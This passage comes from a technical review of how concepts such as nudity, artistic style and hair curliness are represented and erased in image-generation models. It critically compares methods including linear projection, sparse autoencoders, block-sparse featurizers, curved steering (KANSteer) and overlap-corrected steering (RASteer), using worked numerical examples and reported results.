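A cleaner experiment would remove directions by projection, one at a time, and keep everything else fixed. It could follow language-model research, where *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced the idea of removing a property from a model's vectors and measuring how its behaviour changes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with BERT and compared each removal with removing the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94.1 percent of words correctly.

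| Property removed | Method | Directions | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Grammatical relations | Mean difference | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed parts of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Detailed parts of speech | Mean difference | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad parts of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
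| Broad parts of speech | Mean difference | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |

For two of the three properties, INLP reduced accuracy less than removing random directions did, so we can't infer anything about grammar from its effect. Removing the mean-difference directions reduced accuracy far more than removing random ones for all three properties. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the model the correct grammatical labels again, its accuracy returned to about 97 percent, which confirms that the missing grammatical information had caused most of the drop.

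An experiment on an image model could start by removing the mean-difference direction from the cross-attention output of every layer. After each removal, researchers would test the model on new and varied prompts. They would record how often the concept still appears, how much the concepts meant to be kept change, and whether linear and nonlinear classifiers can still detect the concept in the cross-attention outputs.

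After the first removal, the differences between the original pairs average to zero, so researchers have to estimate the next direction from new images. They could run the edited model on the estimation prompts, sort its images by whether they still show the concept, and take the difference between the two groups' average activations. They should also make each new direction perpendicular to the earlier ones, as PARSE does.

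The random directions used as a control should match the concept directions in how much squared length they remove, as well as in number. In BERT, removing 12 to 45 random directions lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 points, because random directions contain little of the vectors' length. Removing a few concept directions would therefore have a larger effect than removing the same number of random ones, even if it only disrupted the image in general and didn't target the concept.

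The experiment also needs the best single direction researchers can find, estimated from many kinds of prompt and corrected for unrelated variation, as LEACE does. Suppose nudity appears in 60 percent of test images before erasure, 20 percent after one direction is removed, and 4 percent after two or more are removed. If removing the best single direction also brings the rate to 4 percent with no more damage, the initial estimate was poor and one dimension is enough. If the rate stays near 20 percent, erasing nudity at that site takes a second direction. If the rate never falls below 20 percent, however many directions are removed, and no classifier can detect nudity at the site, researchers should repeat the removal at a second site as well, such as self-attention.

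Textual inversion, which searches for a new token that produces a given subject, could then measure what remains, with the same training budget for every edited model. This test would need its own control, because textual inversion can also find tokens for subjects that were not in the model's training data. Running the same search for a newly invented character would show how often this happens. Only recovering the erased concept more often than that is evidence that it is still in the model.

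## Do learned features split a concept into parts?

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, *PEAK* found learned features that mostly control different parts of nudity, such as breasts or bellies, so removing some of them leaves the rest. But the method that learns these features builds everything from single directions, so it would split any concept with several dimensions into pieces. The number of pieces depends on how researchers train the method and select the features, so it doesn't measure the concept's dimension.

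Most of the methods so far start from a named concept and look for its directions. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions from a model's activations, and researchers then look for the ones that match a concept.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a list of numbers, most of them zero, and reconstructs the vector from that list. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) trained one on the output of a single cross-attention block in Stable Diffusion 1.5. At each denoising step, the block produces a 16 × 16 grid of vectors, each with 1,280 numbers, and the autoencoder treats each vector as a separate example.

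The encoder multiplies the vector by a learned matrix to get one number per feature, called the feature's activation. A sparsity rule keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. The decoder has one direction for each feature, stored as a column of a second matrix. It multiplies each remaining activation by its column and adds up the results. In symbols,

z = TopK(E(x − b)) and x̂ = Dz + b,

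where x is the original vector, x̂ is the reconstruction, E and D are the two matrices and b is an offset. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible.

Suppose three features have the columns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), the offset is zero, and the encoder gives the activations 3, 0.2 and 2. If k is 2, the rule drops the 0.2, and the reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 1.2, 1.6). To remove the third feature, a researcher subtracts its contribution, (0, 1.2, 1.6), from the original vector.

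This design assumes one direction per feature, because a feature can only contribute a multiple of its own column. Suppose a concept fills a plane, with vectors of length 1 pointing every way within it, and only one feature can be active at a time. With four evenly spaced features, a vector halfway between two of them is 45 degrees from each, and the reconstruction misses half of its squared length. This worst-case error falls to 15 percent with eight features and 4 percent with 16. Training therefore rewards using more features, even though the concept still has only two dimensions. Researchers call it feature splitting when several features respond to one concept.

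### Training can change the number of features

Cywiński and Deja score each feature by its share of the total activation on images with the concept, minus its share on other images. They block the highest-scoring features by giving their activations a negative sign. Across 20 kinds of object, they selected an average of 1.9 features per object. They tuned the cutoff separately for each object, so this average reflects what worked best in their method, not a count of every feature related to the object. Even randomly chosen features identified the objects much better than chance, which suggests that information about an object is spread across many features.

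Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *SAEmnesia*, showed that further training can gather a concept into one feature. They took an ordinary sparse autoencoder, assigned each object its highest-scoring feature, and continued training with an added term that rewards activity in that feature when the prompt names the object. For flowers, the top score rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404, while most other features became largely inactive. After they steered one feature per object, a classifier failed to recognize the object in 94.7 percent of images, compared with 87.2 percent for SAeUron. This training did not change the image generator, so it changed the number of features representing each concept but not the geometry of the generator's concepts.

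Cassano and colleagues steered two features for nudity because their training data had two prompts about it, "naked man" and "naked woman". When they steered both, a detector found 9 exposed body parts in images generated from the I2P prompts, compared with 18 for SAeUron.

However, SAeUron's own result is very uncertain. Gaintseva and colleagues also list 18 detections, but Wu and colleagues counted 372 out of 612. In their test, SAeUron removed most exposed feet (from 46 to 8) but left 130 of 166 bellies and 92 of 182 female breasts. CASteer, which uses a single direction per layer and step, left only 24 detections in total.

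Wu and colleagues used SAeUron's default settings, but its score cutoff and steering strength can need tuning for each concept. Its results therefore don't establish that it found some pieces of nudity and missed others. They also vary too widely, from 18 to 372, to show how many directions nudity has.

### One feature that detects nudity

A single feature can detect nudity very well. *D-Scope* describes a test on SANA-Sprint, a transformer model that can generate an image in one step. The researchers wrote prompts with and without nudity for 40 scenes. They used 20 scenes to select a feature and the other 20, with differently worded prompts, to test it. After human annotators labeled the images, 77 were available for selection and 118 for the test.

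The autoencoder had 18,432 features. For each one, the researchers averaged its 16 highest activations in an image and measured how well this average separated nude images from the rest. They kept the best feature and did not train an additional classifier.

On the test images, the feature had an AUROC of 0.980, so it scored the nude image higher in 98 percent of pairs of one nude and one non-nude image. Averaging over 4 positions or all 1,024 hardly changed the result.

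Of the 83 test images without nudity, 40 were hard cases, such as swimwear, sports clothing, bare limbs or close-ups of faces. *D-Scope* doesn't score these separately, but the overall AUROC sets a lower limit on their score. The 35 nude images and 83 others form 2,905 pairs, and the feature ranks about 58 of them wrongly. Even if all of these errors fell among the 1,400 pairs that include a hard case, the AUROC for those pairs would be about 0.96. The feature evidently responds to more than bare skin, but it could still do badly on one kind of hard case, such as swimwear, if most of the errors fall there.

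None of this shows that the feature controls nudity, because the researchers measured its activation but never changed it. Suppose nude figures always raise two activations, s and t, and later layers use only t to draw them. A detector that reads s would be perfect, but setting s to zero would not change the image.

For each of ten artistic styles, the researchers selected one feature and reversed its activation, with mixed results. For each model, they reported results from the autoencoder that suppressed the target styles best while a classifier still recognized at least 90 percent of other styles and of objects. On average, the target style became unrecognizable in 53.8 percent of images from SANA-Sprint and 44.0 percent from a second model, Nitro-1-PixArt. Changing the feature for a different style had this effect in only 3.5 and 1.2 percent of images, respectively, so the selected features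 affected the right styles.

| Style | Suppressed in SANA-Sprint | Suppressed in Nitro-1-PixArt |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 100% | 52.5% |
| Pencil Drawing | 100% | 87.5% |
| Neon Lines | 2.5% | 90% |
| Pop Art | 5% | 92.5% |
| Red Blue Ink | 5% | 0% |

If a failure meant that a style had several dimensions, Neon Lines would have several in one model and about one in the other. That is possible, but it's at least as likely that only one of the autoencoders happened to learn a good feature for Neon Lines.

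Single features did better at adding things. In 1,000 edits, such as turning a dress red, one feature's direction had on average 69 to 82 percent of the effect of a reference direction, depending on the model. The reference is the mean difference between activations with and without the edit, computed separately for each image. Because it is also a single vector, the comparison doesn't test whether an edit needs more than one direction. The same image-and-text model selected the features, chose the best strength for each edit and scored the results, which may have inflated the scores.

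### Removing nudity piece by piece

The experiment in *PEAK* does test control. Its autoencoder has only 1,280 features, the same as the number of entries in each activation vector, and on average 32 are active at a time. To find features for nudity, the researchers used the 100 prompt pairs described earlier. They scored each feature by multiplying its average activation by the share of denoising steps at which it was among the strongest. They kept the features that scored above a chosen percentile for the nude prompts but not for the prompts paired with them.

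The paper uses seven features in one experiment and lists six for the removal test. The percentile cutoff determines the number of features, so a stricter cutoff would give fewer.

The researchers sorted the six features by the body part where they were active, then set different groups to zero. The table shows how many exposed body parts NudeNet detected on I2P.

| Features set to zero | Armpits | Bellies | Breasts |
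|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 132 | 283 |
| Two armpit features | 21 | 90 | 194 |
| One belly feature | 102 | 37 | 250 |
| Three breast features | 38 | 52 | 7 |
| All six | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Removing one group of features mostly affects its own body part and leaves many detections of the others. But the groups aren't independent. Removing the three breast features also eliminated 67 percent of armpit detections and 61 percent of belly detections, perhaps because the model usually covers the breasts with a shirt.

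The choice of features mattered. The full method trains the model's weights to keep the selected features near zero, which reduced total detections from 582 to 6. The same training with seven random features left 619 detections. Random read vectors did work in the earlier experiment on celebrities, but there training could adjust what the edits wrote into the layer's output. Here it only suppresses the features it is given.

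The removal test is good evidence that nudity, as measured by NudeNet, has parts that a model can draw separately. It is weaker evidence that erasing nudity takes six directions, or even two. Bellies and armpits count as parts only because the detector includes them. The three breast features alone removed 98 percent of breast detections, but the researchers didn't test them one by one.

*PEAK* also does not compare its features with the best single direction at the same block. In Wu and colleagues' test, CASteer's mean-difference directions left only 4 bellies, 2 armpits and 4 female breasts. One direction per layer can therefore remove all these parts together, although CASteer acts on every cross-attention layer and *PEAK*'s features belong to a single block. A fair test would be to remove the mean-difference direction at that block and check which body parts remain.

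### Learning groups of directions

If feature splitting results from giving each feature one direction, giving it several should reduce the splitting. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested this with block-sparse featurizers, in which each feature is a group of directions and each direction has its own activation. The sparsity rule measures a group's size as the square root of the sum of its squared activations, and keeps all the activations in the largest groups.

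In a block-sparse featurizer, a group's joint size measures how strongly a concept is present, and its individual activations show which version is present. Suppose three groups have the activations (0.6, −0.8), (0.9, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). Their joint sizes are 1, 0.9 and 0.71, so a rule that keeps only the group with the largest joint size keeps both activations in (0.6, −0.8). A rule that keeps the two largest of the six numbers would keep 0.9 and 0.6 but lose the −0.8.

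Fel and colleagues first used artificial data, making each data point by adding together a few known factors. Some factors were single directions, and others were shapes such as circles and spheres. They then matched each factor to the learned feature that best predicted its presence and measured how much of the factor's variance that feature reconstructed. Three versions of the block-sparse featurizer recovered 93 to 97 percent on average, close to the maximum of 99 percent. A standard sparse autoencoder recovered about 53 percent.

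The test confirms that a standard autoencoder breaks up factors with several dimensions. But the data follow the same assumptions as the new method, and the score allows only one feature per factor, so a standard autoencoder that represented a circle accurately with four features would still score badly. The test also assumes that concepts have several dimensions, so it can't show that they do.

### Two to four dimensions per concept

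Fel and colleagues measured how many bits it takes to describe the activations of a real network, DINOv3, using groups of directions of different sizes. DINOv3 is a vision model that converts images to vectors but doesn't generate images. With larger groups, the errors are smaller and listing the active features takes fewer bits. For example, choosing one of 100 groups takes 6.6 bits, while choosing three of 300 separate features takes 22.1. But a larger group also needs more numbers each time it is active, which wastes bits if its directions are rarely used together. Groups of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions.

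Fel and colleagues also measured how much of its space each group used. Their measure, the stable rank, is the total squared length divided by the squared length along the strongest direction. For the earlier spectrum with shares of 70, 20 and 10 percent, the stable rank is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Even when they allowed 16 directions per group, the average levelled off at about three. They conclude that DINOv3's concepts typically have two to four dimensions.

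Stable rank can be low even when there are many weak directions. If the strongest of 16 directions has a third of the total and the other 15 share the rest equally, the stable rank is 3, while the 1 / Σp² formula gives 7.1. The estimate is also an average over the groups the method learned, including groups for lighting and shadow, and isn't specific to nudity or taken from an image generator.

InceptionV1, an older image classifier, provides the clearest case of splitting. Earlier researchers had found many neurons and autoencoder features that each responded to curved lines at a narrow range of angles. Fel and colleagues found one group that covers every angle, and they call the existence of many separate autoencoder features an artifact of the method. The angle is a single number, but the activations follow a curved path, so capturing most of the group's variation takes six directions.

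*PEAK*'s six nudity features might also be parts of one group. Training a block-sparse featurizer on the same activations would test this. If a single group were active for armpits, bellies and breasts, the six features would be parts of one concept with several dimensions. If each body part had its own group instead, "nudity" would be a label for several concepts that often appear together.

### Steering within a group in SDXL

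Fel and colleagues also trained a block-sparse featurizer on SDXL, in which the pretzel group had 16 directions. They prompted the model for a pretzel and set the group's activations to values that had occurred in real use. Different values produced different pretzels. For a hat, a man and coffee, they arranged such values in a two-dimensional grid and generated an image for each point. Neighbouring points tended to give similar images, but the rows and columns had no clear meaning.

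The evidence is a set of example pictures, with no score and no comparison with single directions or random groups of the same size. Because the prompt already asks for a pretzel, the pictures show how pretzels differ from each other, not what determines whether one is present. One direction could still be enough to remove the pretzel, even if its appearance varies along 16 directions. Setting the strongest direction in the group to zero, and then the whole group, would show whether removing the pretzel takes more than one direction.

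## Do concepts follow curved paths rather than straight lines?

Some concepts follow curved paths. In FLUX.1, the activations for hair that ranges from straight to coily bend roughly as much as a half circle, and steering along a fitted curve produces the stages in between better than steering along a straight line. But this evidence comes from ordered scales, such as hair curliness, weather and age. The few related tests on nudity and artistic style don't show that either one is curved.

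### Detecting a concept and moving through it

A single direction can be enough to detect a concept without being enough to reach its intermediate states. Suppose that five stages of hair curliness are evenly spaced along a half circle:

| Stage | Activation | Nearest point on the line from first to last | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Slightly wavy | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0) | 0.71 |
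| Wavy | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Curly | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0) | 0.71 |
| Coily | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0 |

The first number falls steadily from 1 to −1, so a detector that uses only the direction (1, 0) orders all five stages correctly. But steering in a straight line from straight to coily hair passes through (0, 0) instead of wavy hair at (0, 1). Later layers may never have received a vector like (0, 0) in training, so the resulting image is hard to predict.

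The path spans two dimensions even though a single number specifies each position along it, as with a quarter circle. SVD on the five centred points attributes 78 percent of the variance to one direction and 22 percent to the other. Projecting out (1, 0) moves both ends of the path to (0, 0) but leaves wavy hair unchanged, so an erasure method that estimates its direction from extreme examples can miss the intermediate ones.

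Researchers first studied this question in language models. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and found that the average activations for the seven days form a loop. When they steered in a straight line from one day to another, the model's answers jumped between days that aren't neighbours. When they steered along a curve fitted through the averages, the answers went through the days in order. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) report that some concepts bend more than others, and that curved steering helps most where the bending is strong.

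### Five stages of hair in FLUX

Some concepts, unlike weekdays, have meaningful intermediate states. Wavy hair, for example, falls between straight and coily. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) used such states to test whether concepts follow curved paths in an image generator. For each concept, they wrote five prompts that differ only in one phrase. For human age, the stages are preteen, teenage, young adult, middle-aged and elderly. All five images start from the same noise, so they share most of their layout and background.

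Butt and colleagues recorded the vector that one block of FLUX.1 [schnell] adds to each image patch. This block is the last of the 19 that have separate weights for text and image. When they removed everything the block adds, the images no longer followed the prompt's description of hair, expression or season.

Before fitting anything, they discarded the 1 percent of patches with the longest vectors. The longest were 120 to 160 times the median length, and they estimated that such patches would make up about 99 percent of the total squared length. Removing them from the model did not visibly change the images. An SVD of the raw activations at this site would therefore mostly describe patches that have nothing to do with the concept.

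To measure curvature, Butt and colleagues drew a line from the average activation for the first stage to the average for the last. They then measured how much of the displacement from the first stage to each intermediate stage lies off that line, on a scale from 0 (all on the line) to 1 (perpendicular to it). The result was above 0.4 for every intermediate stage of every concept, and typically above 0.7. In the half-circle example, the values for the intermediate stages are 0.92, 0.71 and 0.38.

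Butt and colleagues conclude that at most 30 percent of the displacement lies along the line. But they call their measure a "residual norm", which suggests a ratio of lengths. If so, 30 percent is too low. By Pythagoras' theorem, a displacement of length 1 with a component of 0.7 perpendicular to the line has a component of about 0.71 along it.

A large deviation also doesn't prove that the stages form a curve. If each of the five stages had its own direction, perpendicular to the other four, with no order among them, every intermediate stage would still have a deviation of 0.87. The measurements rule out a straight line, but they would look much the same for five unrelated categories. To show that the stages form a path, researchers need to predict some of them from the others.

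### Steering along a fitted curve

Butt and colleagues' method, KANSteer, learns two functions. The first, e, maps each activation to a single number, its position along the path. The second, γ, maps a position back to a point in activation space. Training adjusts both so that γ(e(x₂)) − γ(e(x₁)) matches the actual difference x₂ − x₁ for every pair of stages, and it penalizes positions that are out of order. KANSteer is named after Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which build functions from learned one-variable curves. γ consists of 3,072 such curves, one for each entry of the activation vector, all taking the same position as input.

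To move an activation x by an amount α along the path, the method adds the vector

v = γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x)).

On the half circle, where position is measured by angle, moving 90 degrees from straight hair at (1, 0) to wavy hair at (0, 1) gives v = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Moving another 90 degrees gives (−1, 0) − (0, 1) = (−1, −1), which is perpendicular to the first vector. The same change in angle therefore requires a different direction at each point.

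Ordinary steering is the special case in which the path is straight. Such a path has the form γ(z) = c + zw, where c is a starting point and w a fixed direction, so

v = [c + (z + α)w] − [c + zw] = αw.

The starting position z cancels out, and every activation receives the same vector.

The table compares the two kinds of steering. Directional CLIP measures how well the change in the image matches the change in the prompt, so higher is better. FID compares the steered images with images generated directly from the prompts.

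| Test | Directional CLIP, straight | Directional CLIP, curved | FID, straight | FID, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [schnell], 1 step | 0.108 | 0.170 | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| [schnell], 4 steps | 0.086 | 0.149 | 38.2 | 28.3 |
| [dev] | 0.053 | 0.110 | 46.7 | 33.8 |
| [schnell], fitted to three stages | 0.050 | 0.110 | 89.1 | 61.7 |

Butt and colleagues fitted the curve to activations from one-step generation and reused it unchanged for the next two rows. As they increased the strength, steering along a straight line tended to leave the hair straight and then suddenly make it curly, while KANSteer made it wavy first. They chose the best strength separately for each stage, so uneven progress along the line can't fully explain straight steering's lower scores.

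For the last row, they fitted both methods to the first three stages and then steered towards all five. For hair curliness, KANSteer was fitted only to straight to wavy hair but still produced curly and coily hair, while steering along a straight line produced artifacts. This is the best evidence that the stages form a path rather than just separate categories.

This is weaker evidence that the path keeps bending. Outside the fitted range, the flexible part of γ no longer contributes, and each entry of the vector becomes a constant times the same function of position. The entries then change in fixed proportion to each other, so the point moves in a straight line. KANSteer therefore also reaches the last two stages along a straight line, but apparently one with a better direction.

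### How curved are the paths?

Butt and colleagues also measured the share of variation along the fitted path that a straight path at constant speed doesn't explain. Over the full range of stages, it was 25 percent for hair curliness and 14 percent for facial expression. A half circle scores only 17 percent, so even values this small can reflect a large bend. However, they may overstate the bending, because the measure counts a straight path at uneven speed as nonlinear.

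On new images, the displacements that KANSteer predicted between stages had an average cosine similarity of 0.55 with the actual ones, compared with 0.37 for a straight line. For hair curliness, the values were 0.88 and 0.20. But KANSteer left 47 percent of the variation in individual patches unexplained, compared with 62 percent for the line. A single curved coordinate describes hair curliness well but describes most of the other concepts incompletely.

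Part of KANSteer's improvement may come from changing some patches more than others, rather than from following a curve. A fixed vector can't do this even when the path is straight. Butt and colleagues describe the path for human age as nearly straight, yet KANSteer did better on age too, raising directional CLIP for "middle-aged" from 0.137 to 0.241 in FLUX.1 [dev].

The comparison also leaves out flat subspaces. Five averages always fit in a flat four-dimensional subspace around their common mean, however much the path bends, so a curve and a subspace can both describe the same averages. The curve also shows which points in the subspace are meaningful, which helps with steering.

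### Counting dimensions at one point

A half circle looks like a straight line close to any one point. Its direction is (0, 1) at the start and (−1, 0) in the middle, so the path is one-dimensional near every point, although as a whole it spans two dimensions. Skierś and colleagues designed ELROND to find the local directions around a prompt in the text embedding.

The method generates thousands of images from one prompt, such as "A picture of a dog", and compares them in pairs. For each pair, it adds noise to the first image, has the model predict the clean version, and measures the squared difference between this prediction and the second image. It then computes the gradient of that difference with respect to the embedding of "dog". Moving the embedding against the gradient makes the prediction more like the second image.

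In symbols, the gradient is

g = 2Jᵀ(prediction − second image),

where the matrix J records how each number in the prediction responds to each number in the embedding. Differences that the embedding can't control drop out of the product. For example, if an embedding had three numbers and the image responded only to the first two, the third entry of every gradient would be zero. The gradients from many pairs therefore span the local subspace, and principal component analysis finds its main directions.

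In the toy model of squares, triangles and circles, only the estimate for circles was wrong. The table also shows recall, the share of the true subspace that the method found, and precision, the share of the estimated subspace that belongs to the true one.

| Shape | True dimensions | Estimated dimensions | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 3 | 3 | 96% | 96% |
| Triangle | 4 | 4 | 94% | 94% |
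| Circle | 6 | 8 | 97% | 73% |

The two extra dimensions for circles seem to be real properties of the model. Moving the embedding along them changed the image six to nine times as much as moving it along random directions outside the estimated subspace. During training, the model received inputs from only 9 of the embedding's 64 dimensions, so it was not trained to ignore the others. A model can therefore respond to directions that no training example used. If the learned tokens that recover erased concepts rely partly on such directions, estimates based on those tokens will be too high for the number of dimensions ordinary prompts use.

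In SDXL, Skierś and colleagues tested whether the directions they found change the image more than random ones of the same length. They used DreamSim, a perceptual distance that is higher when two images look more different. Across five concepts, the distance was between 0.22 and 0.29 for the directions they found and between 0.07 and 0.10 for random ones. When they combined several directions, a vision-language model classified about 97 percent of image pairs as differing mainly in the concept itself.

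In SDXL-DMD, a faster version of SDXL, dogs had 65 directions with more than about 0.12 percent of the variance, people had 68 and cars had 95. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same kind of gradients used between 1,425 and 1,880 features per concept.

These directions describe variation within a concept, such as how one dog differs from another, not whether a dog appears. The counts also apply to one prompt. To look for curvature, researchers would have to compare the local subspaces at several points, such as "young person" and "old person".

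### Earlier work on noisy images

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, compared local subspaces for different images. They wanted to know which changes to a partly denoised image matter to the model, so they measured each small change v by its effect on the U-Net's bottleneck:

size of v = √(vᵀJᵀJv),

where J now records how the bottleneck activations respond to the noisy image. This way of measuring distance is called a pullback metric. SVD of J gives the directions with the largest effects.

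At the start of denoising, these directions led to similar subspaces at the bottleneck for different images, and an edit found on one image also worked on others. Later, the subspaces differed more between images, and the edits transferred less well. The subspaces also changed more from step to step in a model trained on ImageNet's varied pictures than in one trained on faces. A single fixed direction in the noisy image is therefore a better approximation early in denoising and for a narrow range of pictures.

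Park and colleagues assumed that the bottleneck itself is flat because earlier work had found it nearly linear, so their study doesn't test for curvature there. They left open whether transformers have a similarly flat site. KANSteer's results suggest that the block tested in FLUX is not flat, at least for ordered attributes.

### Curved at one site, straight at another

The same change can follow a straight path in one embedding space and a curved path in another. Skierś and colleagues moved SDXL's text embedding in a straight line from "Person" to "Old person" while keeping the noise fixed. The images aged smoothly, but their CLIP image embeddings followed a path that was far from straight.

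Across 700 paths between different concepts, the straight-line distance between the ends averaged only 17 percent of the path's length in CLIP's space. For a half circle, it would be 64 percent. But the average cosine similarity between consecutive steps was −0.47, close to the value of about −0.5 for steps between points scattered at random around a centre. Small steps along a smooth curve would have a positive similarity, so much of the extra length probably comes from jitter between images rather than a smooth bend.

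### Nudity and artistic style

The 22 concepts in Butt and colleagues' list of prompts include moon phases, rusting iron and toasting bread, which all have an obvious order. The list doesn't include nudity, any artist's style or any person's identity. Artists' styles have no comparable order in which Monet, for example, would fall halfway between Van Gogh and Picasso.

*Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on sexual content. It uses pairs of similar prompts, such as a nude woman walking towards the surf and a woman in a bikini bottom doing the same. It compares adding a constant vector to the activations with having a small neural network calculate a different shift for each activation.

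| Model | Method | Unsafe images | CLIP score for ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image | No steering | 41.5% | 0.35 |
| Z-Image | Constant vector | 7.3% | 0.34 |
| Z-Image | Neural network | 4.7% | 0.33 |
| Infinity | No steering | 41.5% | 0.32 |
| Infinity | Constant vector | 19.5% | 0.32 |
| Infinity | Neural network | 9.8% | 0.22 |

Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that even a single category of unsafe content has a complex, nonlinear boundary, but their results provide little support for this. Nearly all the percentages for sexual content are multiples of 1/41, which suggests that they tested only 41 images per method. If so, the two methods differ by only one image on Z-Image. On Infinity, which isn't a diffusion model, the network halved the number of unsafe images but made ordinary images match their prompts much less well.

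Even if the network clearly performed better, that wouldn't show that nudity follows a curved path. Nude figures in photographs and in ink drawings might need different shifts, and those shifts could all lie in one flat subspace.

In *Steering Fields*, Facchiano, Lenssen and colleagues (2026) recalculate the direction at every denoising step. Given the current noisy image, they compare the model's predictions for the user's prompt, for "clothed" and for "nude", then move the prediction for the prompt towards "clothed" and away from "nude". On 79 unsafe prompts, this reduced the rate of detected nudity in FLUX.1 from 70.7 to 37.3 percent. ESD, the best of the weight-changing erasure methods they adapted to FLUX.1, left the rate at 41.9 percent.

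But their main comparison doesn't include a fixed vector at the same site, so it can't show how much the recalculation helps. At a different site in FLUX.1, *SHIFT* weakened Snoopy just as well when it used the first step's vectors at every step as when it used separate vectors for each step.

*Stylization as Geodesic Navigation on Diffusion Manifolds* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a curved route from a photograph of a face to an image in the desired style. The method starts with a weighted average of the two images' noisy latents, then adjusts it to bring its activation at the U-Net's bottleneck closer to the same weighted average of the two images' activations. The target is a straight line at the bottleneck, and the route may curve among the latents to follow it. Li and colleagues take the curvature from earlier work, including Park and colleagues' study, and don't test it. The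 route also joins two particular images, so it isn't evidence that an artist's style is curved as a concept.

Researchers could apply Butt and colleagues' procedure directly to nudity by prompting for the same person in a coat, a T-shirt and swimwear, then topless and nude, with the same noise each time. They could measure how far the three middle stages lie from the straight line between the coat and the nude figure, then project out that line's direction and generate all five images again. If the path bends like a half circle, the projection should affect fully nude figures most and leave much of what distinguishes topless ones. CASteer's results in SDXL loosely fit this pattern, since most of the detections that remained after a single projection were mild, but any incomplete erasure might produce the same result.

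## Why does removing an unsafe direction also change harmless content?

A concept direction usually overlaps with the directions of harmless concepts, so steering along it changes them too. Removing the overlap reduces this damage, and for cartoon characters it also makes the erasure stronger. The original and corrected directions are both single vectors, so damage to harmless concepts doesn't show that the target concept has several dimensions. For nudity, the overlap probably includes bare skin and bodies in general, but researchers have hardly measured how erasure changes swimwear, skin tone or medical images.

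### Splitting the direction

Suppose the retained concepts all lie along (1, 0), and the target's direction is f = (0.6, 0.8). Then f splits into (0.6, 0), which lies in the span of the retained concepts, and (0, 0.8), which lies outside it. With many retained concepts, the first part is the projection of f onto their span, and the second is the remainder.

In *RASteer*, Wu and colleagues measure the overlap, o, as the squared length of the part of f that lies inside the span. Because f has length 1, o ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (f lies entirely within the span). In the example, o is 0.6², or 0.36.

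RASteer starts with the same mean-difference direction as CASteer and estimates a direction for each retained concept in the same way. At every layer and denoising step, it removes a fraction 1 − o of the inside part, where o is the overlap, and rescales the result to length 1. With an overlap of 0.36, it removes 64 percent of (0.6, 0), which leaves (0.216, 0.8). Rescaling gives (0.26, 0.97), which has a cosine of 0.93 with f. Removing the inside part completely gives (0, 1), which has a cosine of 0.80 with f.

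The table shows the effect of projecting each direction out of two image patches, one of the target and one of a retained concept.

| Direction | Cosine with f | Target patch (3, 4) becomes | Retained patch (5, 0) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0, 0) | (3.2, −2.4) |
| Calibrated, (0.26, 0.97) | 0.93 | (1.79, −0.48) | (4.66, −1.26) |
| Inside part fully removed, (0, 1) | 0.80 | (3, 0) | (5, 0) |

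The calibrated direction is a compromise between the original direction and full removal. The original direction erases the target patch, but it also reduces the retained patch's first number by 36 percent and changes its second from 0 to −2.4. Full removal leaves the retained patch unchanged, but (3, 0) of the target patch remains. If later layers can draw the target from that remainder, the erasure fails.

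RASteer protects retained concepts least when they overlap most with the unsafe direction. At an overlap of 0.04, it removes 96 percent of the part of the unsafe direction shared with those concepts. At an overlap of 0.81, it removes only 19 percent, and the adjusted direction has a cosine similarity of 0.996 with the original, so the steering is almost the same as CASteer's.

### What RASteer improves

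CASteer's clipping acts as a gate that selects which patches to steer. Wu and colleagues tested it by erasing the video-game character Sonic while trying to keep Snoopy. At the default threshold, the gate selected 65 percent of Snoopy's activations and missed 21 percent of Sonic's. In their example picture, Snoopy turned into an ordinary dog. Some of the missed Sonic activations may come from background patches, but the wrongly selected Snoopy activations show that the direction contains a lot that the two characters share.

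With Snoopy as the target, RASteer changed Mickey Mouse much less than CASteer did. Mickey's FID, measured against pictures from the unsteered model, was 82 with RASteer and 180 with CASteer. CLIP still recognized Mickey in 99.6 percent of pictures with RASteer and 94.6 percent with CASteer, so recognition rates alone would not show most of the difference.

Correcting for overlap also made the erasure stronger. CLIP recognized Snoopy in 10.8 percent of pictures with the full method, and in 25.4 percent when Wu and colleagues switched off the correction. The rescaling is a likely reason, because once the shared part is smaller, more of the steering acts on features specific to Snoopy.

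There is less evidence for RASteer's calibration rule. Removing the shared part completely left Snoopy recognizable in 12.1 percent of pictures, close to RASteer's 10.8 percent, and damaged the retained characters less. For Van Gogh's style, full removal lowered recognition to 11.2 percent, compared with 32.9 percent for RASteer, but the pictures matched the style's description better by CLIP score. Most of the benefit therefore comes from removing the shared part, and the exact fraction removed seems to matter less.

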